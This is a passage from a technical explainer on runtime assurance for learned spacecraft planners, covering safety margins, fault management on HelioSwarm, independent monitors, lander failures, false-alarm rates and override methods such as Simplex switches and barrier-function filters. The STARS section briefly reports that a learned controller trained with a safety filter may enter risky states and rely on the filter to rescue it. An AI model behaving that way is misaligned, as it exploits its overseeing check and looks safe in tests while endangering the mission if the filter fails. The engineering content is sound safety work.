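A battery may take minutes to run down, but the planner still has to act before the charge reaches its lower limit. The spacecraft in Dunlap and colleagues' inspection simulation uses 15 watts continuously. By their figures, a 300 cm² solar panel would supply about 23 watts when facing the Sun, so it can recharge the battery only when it points within about 49 degrees of the Sun. If the panel faces directly away, the spacecraft has to turn 131 degrees before the battery can recharge. At 2 degrees per second, the turn takes just over a minute and drains about 0.8 kJ from the battery. The spacecraft therefore has to start turning with at least 1.8 kJ to avoid falling below the 1 kJ limit.

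A wheel command affects the battery's charge only indirectly, by changing the satellite's rotation, which changes the panel's angle and therefore the charging power. Dunlap and colleagues therefore raise the required charge as the panel turns away from the Sun. Their model assumes that the Earth never blocks the sunlight, but a satellite in low orbit can spend about 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow. This one would use over 31 kJ in that time, and it starts with at most 7 kJ. A real satellite would need a much larger battery to use the same limit.

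Temperature also changes slowly. In direct sunlight, the side of the craft that the simulation tracks would warm by roughly 1 °C every six minutes, so a plan that looks safe for its first few minutes can still end with the temperature above the limit.

Fuel differs from both because the vehicle cannot recover what it burns. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) limits the total change in velocity that the thrusters may produce over a mission or a spacecraft's life. The planner should have only part of this budget. Engineers must first reserve enough for the fallback to work from the worst permitted state, and then enough for the rest of the mission.

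### Limits that conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. For example, an inspection craft has to point its sensor at the target and keep the sensor at least 40 degrees away from the Sun. It can't do both when the target is within 40 degrees of the Sun. If the craft holds its position relative to the target and the Sun passes directly behind the target, the conflict lasts about 23 minutes in low orbit. Sunlight can permanently damage the sensor, while waiting only delays the inspection, so the Sun limit should be hard and pointing at the target should be a preference.

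McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, simulated a similar conflict on a CubeSat with no learned component. Its antenna had to face the Earth while its sensor avoided the Sun. They allowed the craft to break the antenna limit when the two conflicted, because a satellite communicates with the ground only during scheduled windows. In one run, it broke that limit after about 1,100 seconds. When they repeated the run with the Sun limit as the flexible one, the craft broke it at about 1,800 seconds.

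They also started 5,000 runs from random states inside all the limits, with a 5% buffer. Not counting the antenna limit, the craft stayed within its limits in 98.32% of runs, leaving 84 failures. About half of these broke the Sun limit, and failures were more common when certain reaction wheels started near their top speed. Such a wheel has little capacity left to turn the craft, so some starting states may have been unrecoverable. Other runs may have failed because the filter passed on the original command whenever it could not find a solution. The simulation had perfect sensors and no disturbances, so the failure rate on a real satellite could be higher.

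### Tracing faults to responses on HelioSwarm

A larger margin for a failed thruster helps only if engineers have anticipated that failure and given the vehicle a way to detect it. In model-based fault management, they look for possible faults in a description of the whole spacecraft that software can analyse. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, updated in August 2026, describes how this method is used on HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine satellites that will study turbulence in the solar wind.

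Engineers from Qualtech Systems modelled the satellites' subsystems in SysML v2, a standard language for describing systems, and linked them to the mission's goals. Their software translated this into a model of failures. From that model, mission designers generated a table of failure modes and effects, which traces each fault to its consequences, and a fault tree, which traces a bad outcome back to the faults that could cause it. The software also recommended design changes, such as where to put sensors. According to NASA, engineers often add fault management only after designing the normal system, when it can do little to prevent problems.

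For the docking craft, the forward analysis would show that a stuck thruster valve weakens braking and so lengthens the stopping distance. The craft could detect the fault by comparing commanded with measured deceleration, and respond by retreating while it still had room. If it had no sensor accurate enough for that comparison, the analysis would show this while there was still time to add one.

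The HelioSwarm demonstration used early design information, so it shows that the software can produce the analyses, but not that they will catch the faults that matter in flight. Joyner describes a separate HelioSwarm method for choosing responses. Engineers analyse a wide range of faults in advance, so that when a satellite malfunctions, operators can see how each possible response would affect the mission's scientific progress and choose one. Operators will often have time for this when satellites are tens to thousands of kilometres apart, but a craft five metres from its target has to carry its response on board.

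### How margins go wrong

Even a carefully calculated margin will be wrong if it assumes the wrong delay. Dunlap and colleagues' learned controller chose a new command only every ten seconds, but they ran their filter every second because a filter that acted only every ten seconds could fail to keep the craft safe. If the total delay in the docking example were 10 seconds instead of 3, the distance needed with acceleration would rise from 3.8 to 7.5 metres. A monitor that waits for several bad readings before it trips also adds to the total delay.

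Equipment can also weaken after engineers set the limits. *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (Foust, 2026) reports that Katalyst Space's Link spacecraft, launched in July 2026 to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope, lost two of its three reaction wheels within weeks. Engineers stabilised it with thrusters, but Katalyst and NASA decided that attaching it to Swift was no longer feasible. Any limit that relied on three working wheels would then have been wrong. Where possible, the onboard software should update its limits from the braking or turning it measures.

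A limit that suits one phase of a mission can be wrong for the next. If the docking craft captures a satellite of its own mass, the same thrust produces half the acceleration, and the stopping distance with acceleration rises from 3.8 to 5.7 metres. The original limit would also have made docking impossible, because it allows for a position error of 0.5 metres and so permits no movement towards the target within the last half metre. For contact, engineers need a more accurate position estimate and limits on speed and alignment. Wang and colleagues point out that after contact, the conditions that matter are the grip, the load on it and the motion of the two joined craft.

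Very cautious limits can leave the planner with nothing useful to do. Even in the inspection simulation, where the filtered controllers completed their task, they used 46% more fuel than the unfiltered ones. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes a way to add caution only where it is needed. Designers check a planned path against a more accurate model of the motion. If the path comes too close to the target, they raise the assumed manoeuvre error enough to offset the worst violation, though this means the spacecraft can't get quite as close to the target.

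Engineers can often keep the margin and change what the planner is allowed to do. If a camera on the docking craft has to come within 5 metres of the target, the 6.4-metre limit at 0.2 m/s keeps it too far away. At 0.16 m/s the craft needs only 4.6 metres, even if it has lost a thruster and the planner accelerates throughout the delay.

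## Building a monitor that does not share the planner's errors

The 6.4-metre limit protects the docking craft only if the monitor has the right distance. Suppose the planner and the monitor use the same range sensor, and it reads 3 metres too high. When the craft closes to 5 metres, both take the distance to be 8 metres, and the monitor does not trip. Much of the work of building a monitor goes into making sure it does not share the planner's errors.

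### Three separate questions

Engineers can build a monitor to answer any of three questions, and each one needs different information.

| Question | What the monitor compares | A bad answer on the docking craft |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vehicle healthy? | Commands with their measured effects, and sensors with one another | The craft brakes half as hard as it should |
| Will this command break a limit? | The present or predicted state with the limits | The next burn would leave too little room to stop |
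| Is the planner in a situation it was tested for? | Present conditions, or activity inside the network, with those in training and tests | The target is tumbling faster than in any test |

The vehicle's health comes first because the limits depend on it. When the docking craft lost one braking thruster, its stopping distance rose from 3.8 to 6.4 metres. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, describes a health check that aircraft already use on satellite navigation. The receiver measures its distance from several GPS satellites and tests whether the measurements agree. If one satellite's signal is faulty, its measurement disagrees with the others.

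The monitor should normally use the check against limits to decide whether to stop a command. The familiarity of the situation is weaker evidence of whether the command is safe, because a planner can make a dangerous choice in a familiar situation and a good one in a new situation.

### Checking the present and the next few seconds

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit monitors, which test the vehicle's state against a formula, from implicit ones, which project its motion forward and test the result. The satellite turning towards the Sun shows the difference. It turns at one degree per second and needs 10 degrees to stop before its 45-degree limit. In this example, the monitor runs once a second and the planner keeps the satellite turning at the same speed.

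| Angle from the Sun now | Outside the 45-degree zone now? | Closest angle if braking starts now | Closest angle if braking starts in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.0° | Yes | 47.0° | 46.0° |
| 55.5° | Yes | 45.5° | 44.5° |
| 54.0° | Yes | 44.0° | 43.0° |

A monitor that tests only the present angle passes all three states, although the satellite is already beyond recovery at 54 degrees. Adding the stopping distance to the formula catches that case. But at 55.5 degrees this formula still passes the planner's command, and by the next check it's too late to stop. A predictive monitor, like the one Abate and colleagues tested, also accounts for how far the satellite will turn if it follows the planner's command for another second, so it trips at 55.5 degrees, with half a degree to spare.

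For a motion this simple, engineers can get the same result by adding the extra second to the formula, and they probably should, because a formula is easier to test. Prediction is more useful when the satellite turns about three axes at once and no convenient formula exists.

The monitor's predictions are only as accurate as its model of the vehicle. If the reaction wheels are 20% weaker than the model assumes, the satellite needs 12.5 degrees to stop instead of 10. Unless a health check catches the weakness first, the monitor will pass commands that it should refuse. If engineers take the monitor's model from the simulator used to train the planner, any error in the simulator will affect both the planner's choice and the monitor's check on it.

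### Recognising unfamiliar situations

The simplest way to tell whether a planner is in a situation it was tested for is to write down the test conditions and compare the current situation with them. If the team tested a docking planner only with targets rotating at less than one degree per second, the monitor can measure the target's rotation and check that it is below that rate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls this operational design domain monitoring. This method covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down, and conditions on camera images are hard to write down.

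Out-of-distribution detectors learn what is normal from data. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes one for networks that sort inputs into classes. Engineers run the network on labelled examples, usually its own training data, and record the activity of an inner layer whenever the answer is correct. For each class, they draw boxes around the recorded values. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the activity falls outside the boxes for the class the network chose.

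An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual an input is, which is only loosely related to whether the network is wrong. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) adds that methods for detecting changes in the data also react to harmless changes, which produces many false alarms. On a rover, the low light of late afternoon might change every picture without changing the safest route. A detector can also miss slow changes. As dust builds up on a lens, for example, each picture may look much like the one before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends looking for shifts across many inputs as well as for single odd ones.

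Other detectors try to predict failure directly. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues built one for learned controllers that move robot arms (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026). They separated the activity inside the controller's network into features and kept those that reliably accompany something a person can name, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". If "gripper about to close" is active without "gripper near the bowl", the robot may be about to grasp at nothing. The monitor computes a score from these features and raises an alarm when the score stays high for several camera frames.

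In simulation, with a controller called π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. The typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. That may be soon enough for a robot arm at a table, but a spacecraft could have left its recoverable set by then. On a physical robot that had to put a pot and its lid on a stove, the best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

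A monitor can also track the planner's output over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks for erratic changes in the actions a robot's controller proposes and separately uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. The second check is meant to catch a robot whose actions are consistent but wrong. Like the detector for robot arms, Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

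### BetterNet's warning

Hobbs and colleagues report a case from orbit in which a detector did give advance warning. Their detector, BetterNet, is a statistical model that predicts a network's performance from its internal activity. They fitted it on simulated runs of the learned planner that later flew on their shoebox-sized 6U CubeSat. BetterNet estimates the probability that the planner will meet its requirements to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of its assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

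On data from the flight, the performance predicted by BetterNet began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, nearly six minutes later.

But the planner was right to give up the pointing to protect the sensor from the Sun, because no satellite can meet both requirements when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the assigned direction. Engineers can calculate the Sun's position far in advance, so simple geometry could have given a similar warning. BetterNet also produces an outlier score, which shows whether the situation differs from the simulated ones. The score stayed low, so a detector that looked only for unfamiliar situations would have given no warning.

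One reported case is not enough to estimate how often BetterNet raises false alarms or misses failures, but it does show why a correct prediction is not enough. If the alarm had triggered an override that restored the pointing, the satellite would have turned its sensor back towards the Sun. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes evaluating each monitor together with the action its alarm triggers. The method restores a robot and its controller to a saved state, tries the possible interventions from there, and compares what it takes to complete the task after each one. By that standard, BetterNet's alarm would have been useful for warning operators of a gap in their data, but harmful as a trigger for repointing.

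### Levels of independence

A detector that reads the planner's network gets all its information through that network. If the camera doesn't show an obstacle, neither the planner nor the detector can react to it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company MSBAI, makes a similar objection to relying on a learned model's own confidence, which shares the model's blind spots and can be high when the model is wrong.

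Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor be simpler than the system it watches and as independent of it as possible. The monitor should also verify its inputs and keep working in the conditions that make the other system fail. Engineers can separate the monitor from the planner at several levels, and each separation removes one way for both to fail together.

| What they separate | Fault that no longer defeats both | What can still defeat both |
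|---|---|---|
| Code | A bug in the planner | A crash of their shared computer |
| Processor | A crashed or overloaded computer | A loss of power |
| Power | A failed battery or power line | A wrong reading from a shared sensor |
| Sensors | A stuck or misaligned sensor | A wrong assumption about the vehicle or its surroundings |
| Assumptions | One team's mistake about terrain or thrust | A hazard that nobody considered |

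The Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo ship for the International Space Station, had no learned planner, but it weighed 20.7 tonnes and could have severely damaged the station in a collision. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes its separate monitoring unit, which had its own computers, software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters and shared only propellant with the main system. The unit compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with data loaded in advance. If it detected danger, it would disconnect the main system and back the ship away.

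The main computer had about half a million lines of code and the monitoring unit had 15,000, so the unit could be tested much more thoroughly. A second company, Rovsing, checked the unit's software independently of its developers. Unlike extra hardware, this check gives some protection against the developers' own assumptions.

Adding identical copies of a computer does not protect against software bugs. The main computer had three identical machines running the same software, so it could survive a hardware fault in one machine, but a software bug would have affected all three. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that shared software faults are the main common-cause concern, and the established defence is to design the components differently. The monitoring unit also had two identical computers, which is one more reason to keep its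 software small.

A CubeSat has no room to duplicate all its hardware, so its designers have to choose which parts of the monitor to make independent of the planner. An independent measurement of the quantity most critical to safety is often a good place to start, and it can require little extra hardware. For example, the currents from the solar panels give a rough direction to the Sun. This is accurate enough to show that the satellite's attitude estimate is badly wrong, even if the monitor runs on the same processor as the planner.

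A planner and its monitor can share information even when their sensors are separate, because cameras and other sensors often feed one model of the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception carry over into this model, so nobody should treat it as the truth. A monitor that checks a rover's route against the planner's map will therefore miss any sand that the map shows as firm ground, although the rover's slip check can still detect it.

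### Two landers with the wrong altitude

Two spacecraft crashed because their software calculated the wrong altitude while at least one sensor was giving correct information. Neither used a learned planner, but the same errors could make a learned planner and its monitor fail together.

The European test lander Schiaparelli entered the atmosphere of Mars on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, explains that when its parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor set a warning flag, and while it remained set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. As a result, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

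The radar altimeter then switched on and worked correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the estimated tilt to find the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so at that tilt a measured distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km.

The software's consistency check between the radar and the motion sensor failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any disagreement would be the radar's fault. Because the lander could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to accept its readings after a time limit. The software combined the correct radar data with the wrong attitude estimate, calculated that the lander was below ground, and released the parachute. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for only 3 seconds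 instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

In the second case, the software rejected a correct measurement. The company ispace (2023) reports that its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander flew over the rim of a lunar crater on 26 April 2023, and the ground dropped by about 3 km. The measured altitude correctly rose sharply. A filter meant to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter rejected the reading because it differed too much from the expected altitude, and the software ignored the altimeter from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander had slowed to less than one metre a second but was still about 5 km above the ground. It would have needed well over an hour to land at that speed, and it ran out of fuel and fell.

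Schiaparelli could have carried a monitor with its own code, processor and battery, and a rule against switching off the thrusters more than 10 metres above the ground. But if that monitor had taken the altitude from the navigation software, it would have received a large negative number and, working as designed, allowed the shutdown.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks based on what is physically possible. An altitude cannot be negative, and a lander cannot drop from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. Schiaparelli also could not have been upside down while its radar was receiving echoes from the surface. These checks need no extra sensors, and the board thought the lander's existing equipment could have achieved a landing even after the attitude error.

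Adding more checks of this kind does not automatically improve safety, however. The filter on Hakuto-R was one such check, and it failed because it treated any disagreement as a sensor error. Schiaparelli's software did something similar when it relied on its attitude estimate without checking it. A disagreement shows only that at least one source is wrong, and the monitor needs more evidence to determine which. On Hakuto-R, a terrain map could have shown that a 3 km jump was expected at the crater rim. The software could also have kept checking the rejected altimeter and started using it again once its readings changed at the lander's rate of descent.

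After completing its critical design review in February 2021, ispace changed the landing site, and the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. A second filter tested in the same simulations could have had the same weakness, even if a different team had written it.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor checks the vehicle once a second and wrongly detects danger in one check out of 10,000. That sounds rare, but there are 86,400 seconds in a day:

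86,400 × 0.0001 = 8.6 false trips a day

If the planner does something dangerous once every 100 days, the operators will see about 860 false trips for each real one. They might loosen the limits or turn the monitor off. A short test may not reveal the problem, because the monitor has about a 70% chance of running for an hour without a false trip.

If the errors are independent, requiring three bad checks in a row would reduce the chance of a false trip to 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, which gives one false trip in about 32,000 years. It would also delay a real trip by 2 seconds, because the third check comes 2 seconds after the first. For the docking craft, whose planner may accelerate during the delay, this raises the distance needed from 3.8 to 4.8 metres, or from 6.4 to 7.9 metres after a thruster failure. The delay can be longer, because a monitor that recognises a real danger in only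 90% of checks has a 73% chance of detecting it in all of the first three.

Real errors often persist from one check to the next. If false readings are still as common overall, but each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next check, they arrive in about 4.3 bursts a day, and a quarter of those bursts last at least three checks. The monitor still requires three bad checks in a row, but it now trips falsely about once a day.

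The rule does not protect against a stuck sensor. If the sensor sticks at a dangerous value, the monitor trips 2 seconds later than it otherwise would, and if it sticks at a safe value, the monitor never trips. Engineers have to detect the fault another way. Most working sensors show slight noise, so a reading that stays exactly the same for many checks is suspicious, especially when the vehicle has received a command that should change it.

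The monitor could instead use three sensors and trip when any two detect danger in the same check. If the sensors' errors are independent and occur at the original rate, false trips happen about once a year. This design adds no delay and still works if one sensor sticks. But three altimeters of the same kind would all have measured the sudden drop at the lunar crater, and a filter like Hakuto-R's could have rejected all three readings. Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together.

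*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that combining several monitors can increase false trips when an alarm from any one of them is enough to cause a trip. Under that rule, five independent monitors, each with the original error rate, would produce about 43 false trips a day.

Brat and Pai suggest that more false alarms may be acceptable when the danger is more serious. This makes sense when a trip does little harm, such as stopping a rover for a few minutes. It is harder to justify if every trip makes a spacecraft back away from its target, because 8.6 retreats a day could use up the propellant the fallback needs for a real emergency.

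## Overriding the planner and handing control back

The harm from a false trip depends on what the override does. It can replace the planner's command with one from a trusted backup, alter the command just enough to make it safe, or change the goal before a lower layer acts on it.

| Method | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a backup | A backup, and a test of whether it can still recover the vehicle | Abrupt, and usually interrupts the task |
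| Filtering the command | A formula or prediction for each limit, and access to low-level commands | Needs a calculation in every control cycle, which may have no solution |
| Changing the goal (a command governor) | Knowledge of how the lower layers follow a goal | Cautious, with little control over speed and torque |

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, and that blocking the current action is not the same as stopping safely. If the override only blocked the docking craft's thrust commands, the craft would keep drifting towards its target at 0.2 m/s.

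### Switching to a backup

A Simplex switch passes the planner's command unchanged as long as the backup could still recover the vehicle afterwards. Suppose the docking craft is 4 metres from its target and closing at 0.2 m/s, and its thrusters can change its speed by 0.01 m/s each second. The learned planner has set a bad waypoint, so the layer below it commands full thrust towards the target. The switch checks the craft once a second, and the backup is full braking. For simplicity, the example assumes no delay and an exact position estimate.

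The switch passes the first four commands. After four seconds, the craft is 3.12 metres from the target and moving at 0.24 m/s. One more second of thrust would bring it to 2.88 metres at 0.25 m/s, and it would then need 3.13 metres to stop. The switch therefore hands control to the backup, which stops the craft 24 centimetres short of the target.

Abate and colleagues used a switch of this kind in their joystick test. Their platform, ASTROS at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rests on an air bearing and rotates almost without friction. The operator tried to steer its laser pointer into a ring about 5.5 metres away, and the software had to keep the laser out. Each check covered 0.6 seconds of the joystick command followed by 15 seconds of the backup. The software calculated a box of possible states for every tenth of a second. Calculating all 156 boxes took about 1 millisecond on average,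 a hundredth of the control cycle. In one run the backup took over after 22.5 seconds, and the laser never entered the ring. At the time of the switch, the software predicted that the backup could return the platform to a proven safe set within 11 seconds.

The switch would treat commands from a learned planner like those from the joystick. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that Wang and colleagues list: the model of the motion, the limits of the actuators, a verified safe set for the backup, and disturbances that stay within known bounds. Navigation software usually estimates its own uncertainty, but the estimate describes how large errors tend to be, so it does not provide such a bound.

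A switch will interrupt the planner unnecessarily if it is set to treat too few states as recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this problem by using current conditions to determine which states are recoverable. In three test runs, the trusted controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a way to schedule the switch in advance, so the software does not have to wait until the vehicle reaches the edge of the recoverable set.

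### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter usually acts earlier than a switch, and more gently. It looks for the safe command closest to the one it received. One common version, the active set invariance filter, solves this problem in every control cycle:

Choose u to minimise ‖u − u₀‖²

subject to ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αᵢhᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every limit i, with u in U

The symbols have these meanings:

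- x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and velocity.
- u₀ is the command that arrives at the filter, and u is the command that the filter sends on.
- U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
- hᵢ(x) is the margin to limit i. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. Engineers call a suitable function of this kind a control barrier function.
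- f(x) is how the state changes without any command, and g(x) is how strongly each command affects that change.
- ∇hᵢ(x) is how much the margin changes when each part of the state changes. The whole first term is therefore the rate at which the margin is growing or shrinking.
- αᵢ is the barrier gain, which sets how fast the margin may shrink.

With a gain of 0.1 per second, the vehicle may use up at most 10% of its remaining margin per second. At the edge, the margin is zero and must not shrink any further.

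For the docking craft, d is the distance to the target, v the closing speed, a the available braking and u the acceleration towards the target. The margin is the difference between the highest speed from which the craft can stop and its actual speed:

h = √(2ad) − v

As the craft closes in, the first term shrinks at a rate of av/√(2ad), and any acceleration u reduces the margin further. The condition therefore becomes:

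u ≤ αh − av/√(2ad)

At 4 metres and 0.2 m/s, with a = 0.01 m/s² and α = 0.1 per second, √(2ad) is 0.283 m/s and h is 0.083 m/s. The highest permitted acceleration is 0.0083 − 0.0071, or about 0.0012 m/s². The filter cuts the requested 0.01 m/s² to that value, while the switch would have passed it unchanged. The next table gives the results at other distances for the same speed and request.

| Distance to target | Command after filtering |
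|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.0100 m/s² towards the target (unchanged) |
| 6 m | 0.0089 m/s² towards the target |
| 4 m | 0.0012 m/s² towards the target |
| 3 m | 0.0037 m/s² of braking |
| 2 m | 0.0100 m/s² of braking (the maximum) |

The gain determines how early the filter acts. At this speed, a gain of 0.1 starts to reduce the request at about 6.3 metres. A gain of 0.5 does not reduce it until 2.8 metres, which gives the planner more freedom but makes the braking more sudden.

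This calculation ignores delay and position error, which change the answer considerably. If the craft could be half a metre closer than it appears, the filter has to use 3.5 metres, and it then commands slight braking of 0.0011 m/s². If 3 seconds also pass before the new command takes effect, and the craft accelerates throughout, the filter has to command 0.0087 m/s² of braking. That is nearly all the braking available, as expected when the craft is only 0.2 metres outside the 3.8-metre docking margin.

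### Changing the goal

If a learned planner outputs waypoints instead of thrust commands, a command governor can adjust the waypoints, as a filter would adjust the thrust. Suppose the docking craft is at rest 10 metres from its target and the planner sets a waypoint half a metre from the target. The conventional controller can overshoot by up to 10% of the distance it moves, here 0.95 metres, which is enough to hit the target. The governor moves the waypoint out to 0.91 metres from the target, so that even the worst overshoot stops just short of it. Once the craft has settled there, it is 0.41 metres from the original waypoint and could overshoot by only 4 centimetres, so the governor can allow that waypoint.

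Hobbs and colleagues, whose CubeSat carried a learned waypoint planner, warn that overrides at the planner's level tend to intervene unnecessarily. Such overrides also have little direct control over torque or speed. Different companies may supply different layers of the control system, so the engineers who build the override may not have access to the lower layers. If they do, they can put a filter beneath the conventional controller to limit the effect of a bad waypoint on the thrusters. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet reported how the overrides for their planner performed.

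The trusted component can also differ from layer to layer. In Grosvenor and colleagues' design, a set of rules determines whether to use a learned agent's output or that of validated software, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm.

### STARS and the speed of space processors

The most extensive work on filters for learned spacecraft control comes from a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), known as STARS. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme trained networks to control simulated satellites that inspect or dock with others. Most were controllers, though some experiments also used a learned planner to choose waypoints. A filter enforced most of the system's 14 safety limits together, and a switch handled those that do not fit the barrier method, such as a cap on total fuel.

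The STARS team found that a network trained with the safety filter running can come to depend on it. If training does not penalise each intervention, the network may enter risky states and rely on the filter to get it out. Such a network may look safe in tests but trigger the filter often, and it would be dangerous if the filter failed.

The team also built a prototype screen on which operators can rank the limits, change their values or turn them off. This is useful when a mission's priorities change, but an operator can also remove a protection by mistake. The team left studies with operators for later work. In a laboratory where drones imitate satellites, the learned controllers and filters kept the simulated spacecraft on task and within their limits despite real disturbances.

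A filter must also finish its calculation before the next command is due, often on a processor much slower than those on the ground. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed several filters for a simulated inspection craft. They estimated that the craft needs at most ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. The table shows their results for the Unibap iX10, a processor that tolerates some radiation, over 10,000 starting states inside the limits with random commands. The typical time is the average of the middle half of the results.

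| Type of filter | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit (limits written as formulas) | 0.12 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Implicit (predicts 20 s of the backup in 10 s steps) | 0.55 ms | 0.79 ms |
| Implicit (the same 20 s in 1 s steps) | 5.6 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Discrete (checks the state 1 s ahead) | 4.2 ms | 17,362 ms |
| Discrete (checks the state 10 s ahead) | 8.8 ms | 60,000 ms (cut off) |

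The discrete filters suit systems that issue commands less often, but they can produce a problem that fast solvers cannot handle. Their typical solve times look acceptable, but one calculation was still running when the researchers stopped it after a minute, long enough for the docking craft to travel 12 metres at 0.2 m/s. Engineers therefore need to base the schedule on the longest solve time they can expect, though a test can only show the longest observed so far.

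Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every filter except the discrete ones can keep up with ten commands a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. But in their tests on ordinary commercial boards, one explicit filter took 148 milliseconds and one implicit filter took 543 when the starting state could be outside the limits. The STARS overview is also too optimistic when it puts the longest times for most filters well below 2 milliseconds. The iX10 runs at up to 3.6 GHz, 27 times the clock speed of Perseverance's processor. Scaling by clock speed alone would raise the explicit filter's longest time from 0.40 to about 11 milliseconds, which would still be fast enough, but nobody in this study tested a fully radiation-hardened processor.

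When a new command is late, the vehicle can sometimes wait for it. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) describes software that engages the fallback at once if the vehicle is physically unsafe. If a command has merely expired, the software engages the fallback only when too little time remains to wait for a replacement. Ignoring delay and position error again, the docking craft has 10 seconds before it must brake if it is 4 metres away and holding 0.2 m/s, so it can wait 6 seconds for a new command but not 12.

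### When no command satisfies every limit

Sometimes a filter's problem has no solution. If the docking craft is 1 metre from the target and moving at 0.2 m/s, the barrier condition requires 0.02 m/s² of braking, twice what the thrusters can provide. The filter should then command full braking, because a slower collision does less damage. It should not pass on the original command, which is what the filter in McQuinn and colleagues' CubeSat simulation did when it found no solution.

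To let the filter relax less important limits when they conflict, engineers add an allowance δᵢ to each flexible limit and a penalty for using it:

Choose u and δ to minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + the sum of pᵢδᵢ²

subject to ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αᵢhᵢ(x) + δᵢ ≥ 0

More important limits have a larger weight pᵢ, and hard limits have no allowance. If no solution satisfies all the hard limits, control has to pass to the backup. A switch needs its own rule for this case, because its backup may also be unable to satisfy every limit.

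How often this happens depends on how strong a safety guarantee the engineers require. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) describes a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, for a simulated satellite. The shield divided the satellite's possible conditions into a finite set of states. It could guarantee safety for the next two decisions in 59.6% of these states, while in 20.4% no action could provide that guarantee. When the researchers required safety for all time, the shield found no acceptable action in any state.

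A state without a guarantee may still be safe, because the method may lack the information to guarantee it. In 1,000 simulated flights with the two-decision shield, every satellite survived the full ten orbits, but all of them failed without it, typically because they ran out of power. Engineers may have to accept a short guarantee to get a usable system, but then the backup must be ready for when the guarantee runs out.

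### When control oscillates

An override can succeed at every step and still leave the vehicle moving back and forth. The planner steers the vehicle towards a limit, the backup steers it away, and once it has a little margin, the planner steers it back.

This happened in flight on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-load. Their software blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

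command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it flew the backup manoeuvre from its present state. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Far from the edge, λ is close to zero and the planner has almost full control. The constant β sets how quickly control shifts between them as h changes. This blend needs no optimisation, which makes it practical for a complicated aircraft.

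The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits in all 14 tests. It exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. When the pilot kept pushing the aircraft down towards the altitude floor, it bobbed gently up and down for nearly a minute. As it sank, λ rose and the backup pulled it up. That increased the margin, so λ fell and the pilot's command pushed it back down.

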